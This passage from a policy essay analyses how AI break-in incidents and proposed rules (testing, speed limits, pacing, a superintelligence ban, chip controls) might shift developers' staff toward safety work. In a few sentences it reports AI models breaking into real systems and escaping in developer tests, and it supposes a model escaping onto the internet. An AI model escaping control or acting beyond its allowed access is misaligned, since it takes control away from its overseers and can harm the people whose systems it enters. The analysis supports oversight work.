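The break-ins seem to have led researchers to expect more harm, as the theory predicts. A source told Axios that the break-ins had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies about how to build stronger models safely. The technology executive Dan Shipper said researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought.

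But both developers known to have paused had found that their own models had broken into real systems. Google had no known accident of this kind and apparently kept going. Models did escape in Meta's tests, but Meta is not known to have paused either, so a developer's own accident is not always enough to make it pause. The July break-ins therefore look like a shock to one company, with limited effects on the others.

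The timing also counts against the strongest form of the view. Anthropic moved its engineers before the break-ins, and no incident forced its November transfer of capabilities staff. Nolan reported that the staff who had already moved by then came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and had moved indefinitely. Amodei wanted to slow down partly because AI progress had sped up. In this respect, the November shift resembles the halt on DNA experiments, when people who were close enough to understand a new capability responded to it. A year of accidents may still have made the shift easier to explain to shareholders.

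Governments showed a similar pattern. President Trump signed an order on AI security on June 2, before the break-ins. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. After the break-ins, the US government produced only the voluntary accord of September. The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but no federal law had followed by early December.

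On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international limits on AI, about a week after a cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits and pensions. He said the attack appeared to have used AI. A shock can therefore lead a politician to call for limits within days, but none of this year's shocks has yet led to a law that would move a developer's researchers to safety work.

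### Which rules would move staff

Congress could impose the caps and penalties that would be risky in a private agreement. The main proposals would hold back different things.

| Proposal | What it would hold back | Likely effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| US review under the June order | Release, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Very little |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced development until rules exist, then any deployment without approval | Frees many capabilities staff, but does not decide where they go |
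| Amodei: mandatory tests | Release, training or internal use of a model judged too dangerous | Depends on how likely developers think they are to fail |
| Amodei: speed limit | Use of a new model to improve the next one | Some, for as long as the wait lasts |
| Amodei: pacing | Training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up | Potentially large |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Little until it has detailed standards |

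None of them is known to require a minimum share of effort for safety, which would be the most direct way to move staff. Suppose a law required every developer to give 30% of its research staff and compute to safety. In the simple cost model, a company that now gives 10% would cut its capabilities work from 90% of the total to 70% and lose about 2.7 months of progress a year. A company already giving 25% would lose less than one month, so the less careful companies would have a strong reason to oppose the law.

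Companies could relabel staff to meet a legal minimum just as they could with a private one, although inspectors could demand records and punish false reports. Congress could start with a smaller requirement, like the NRC's rule that every shift have an engineer. For example, it could require every large training run to have a named safety lead who has the power to stop it and does not report to the people running it. That would move only a few people, but inspectors could check compliance in an afternoon.

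Amodei's other two principles are risk assessments and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. These rules would create work for a modest number of people, but they matter more as a way to check that developers are following the more demanding rules.

### Tests before release and before training

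The existing American review covers only the release of models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order of June 2, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the framework lets developers give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. The order expressly rules out any licensing or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In the order, the president says "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

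Even this order was hard to get. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

A 30-day review could find a dangerous flaw before the public gets the model, but like other release delays, it would hardly slow research. A few people would prepare the model for review and answer questions while everyone else worked on the next model.

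In June, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of any that posed unacceptable risks. By November, he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use too. This stricter position matters for staffing because a company that fails a test and has to stop training loses research time as well as sales, and it can restart only by fixing the problem.

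For example, suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of failing a test that would stop its training for two months. Its expected delay is 0.6 months. If moving a tenth of its capabilities staff to safety for three months would cut that chance to 20%, the expected delay would fall by 0.2 months, or about six days. In the simple model, the move itself would cause a delay of about four days, so even a developer that cares only about speed would benefit. If the test were so easy that nobody expected to fail, the developer would have no such reason to move anyone.

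The test also has to measure the danger, and this is the approach's biggest weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If developers have to pass an imperfect test before they can continue, some of the staff they move to safety will work on passing the test instead of making the model safe.

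### Speed limits and a ban

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. A developer that waits 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15 days of progress if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubles the speed of research.

The wait could also move some staff to safety work. Parekh notes that under Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security teams can use the new model immediately. If a law worked the same way, the company's best model for assisting research would be available only for safety work for two or three months, and some capabilities researchers might temporarily join the teams that could use it. Managers would also be tempted to describe capabilities projects as safety work. The rule would need a clear definition of a "significantly" more capable model, or a developer could release improvements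 in steps too small to trigger the wait.

Amodei's last principle would probably move more people to safety work. As Parekh describes it, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security. Developers at a threshold would need safety results to continue, just as biologists needed weakened bacteria. But Amodei has not said how large those gains should be or how to measure them, and regulators would have to settle both before any researcher had a reason to move.

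The strictest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. These systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

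Such a pause would stop far more capabilities work than any other proposal here, but it would not by itself turn capabilities researchers into safety researchers. Companies might move them to products or smaller models, or lay them off. Companies would have more reason to move them to safety if the new department quickly explained what a company had to show for approval. The permanent ban would also be hard to apply before a training run. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability or is capable of disempowering humanity, and a developer may not know in advance whether a model will meet that definition.

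Amodei writes in his November essay that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Capture and slow lawmaking

Companies that help write the rules may write them to suit themselves. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. How much a rule favors large companies depends on its type. If testing and paperwork take 50 people, that is 1% of the staff at a 5,000-person company and 10% at a 500-person one. A rule that requires developers to devote a minimum share of their effort to safety gives large companies less of an advantage, because the requirement grows with the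 company. Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would spare most start-ups, but a challenger would have to comply in full just as it began to catch up.

Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts while its leaders were warning about the race. Such lobbying is at least as plausible a danger as strict rules that keep newcomers out.

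Officials could also misuse the rules. A president with the power to block a training run could threaten a company for political reasons. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process and protection against favoritism. These safeguards would slow decisions, but companies are more likely to report problems honestly to a regulator they trust.

Congress may be too slow. In June, Amodei worried that the early policy responses were at least a year behind AI's progress. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Parthasarathy was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate on safety.

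States can act sooner. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Publication rules move few researchers to safety work, but they help rivals see what each company is doing.

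The nuclear case suggests a way around the delay. The NRC already existed in 1979, so it could issue orders within months of the accident. Congress could similarly give an agency the power to require AI developers to temporarily keep a minimum share of their staff on safety after certain events, such as a model escaping onto the internet. The agency would then not have to design a response after the next shock, while attention was fading.

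### Developers abroad

American rules alone would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, which is longer than most of the measured leads. A developer that loses 2.7 months a year under the 30% minimum would use up a three-month lead in a little over a year and a seven-month lead in about two and a half years. A temporary rule could end before then, but a permanent one would need a way to slow China too.

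Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is one attempt to reach beyond national borders. Britain wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can control AI systems and tell when they are going wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
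- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The list sets no minimum amount of safety work for developers and no consequence for doing none. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could eventually require real changes. For now, the compact may be useful mainly because it gives the United States and China something modest to agree on. The two countries have already taken a small step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It could help both governments learn of the same danger at about the same time.

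Amodei's main answer to Chinese competition is to limit China's access to chips. He would ban the export of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely. He would also crack down on distillation and better protect model weights and algorithmic secrets.

Chip controls take time to work because they do not remove the chips a developer already has. Suppose a Chinese developer had planned to double its research compute every year, and controls cut off all new chips. In the simple cost model, it would lose only about 0.6 months of progress in the first six months and about 1.6 months in the next six. Real controls would slow it less, because China makes some chips of its own and smugglers bring in others.

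If the chip controls started on the same day as a six-month shift of half the capabilities staff, they would offset less than half of the 1.5 months the American developers lost. If they started six months earlier, they could offset the whole loss. A government that wanted to use the controls to protect a slowdown should therefore tighten them well before it ordered one. The diplomatic damage would then come while the government was still trying to persuade China to slow down too.
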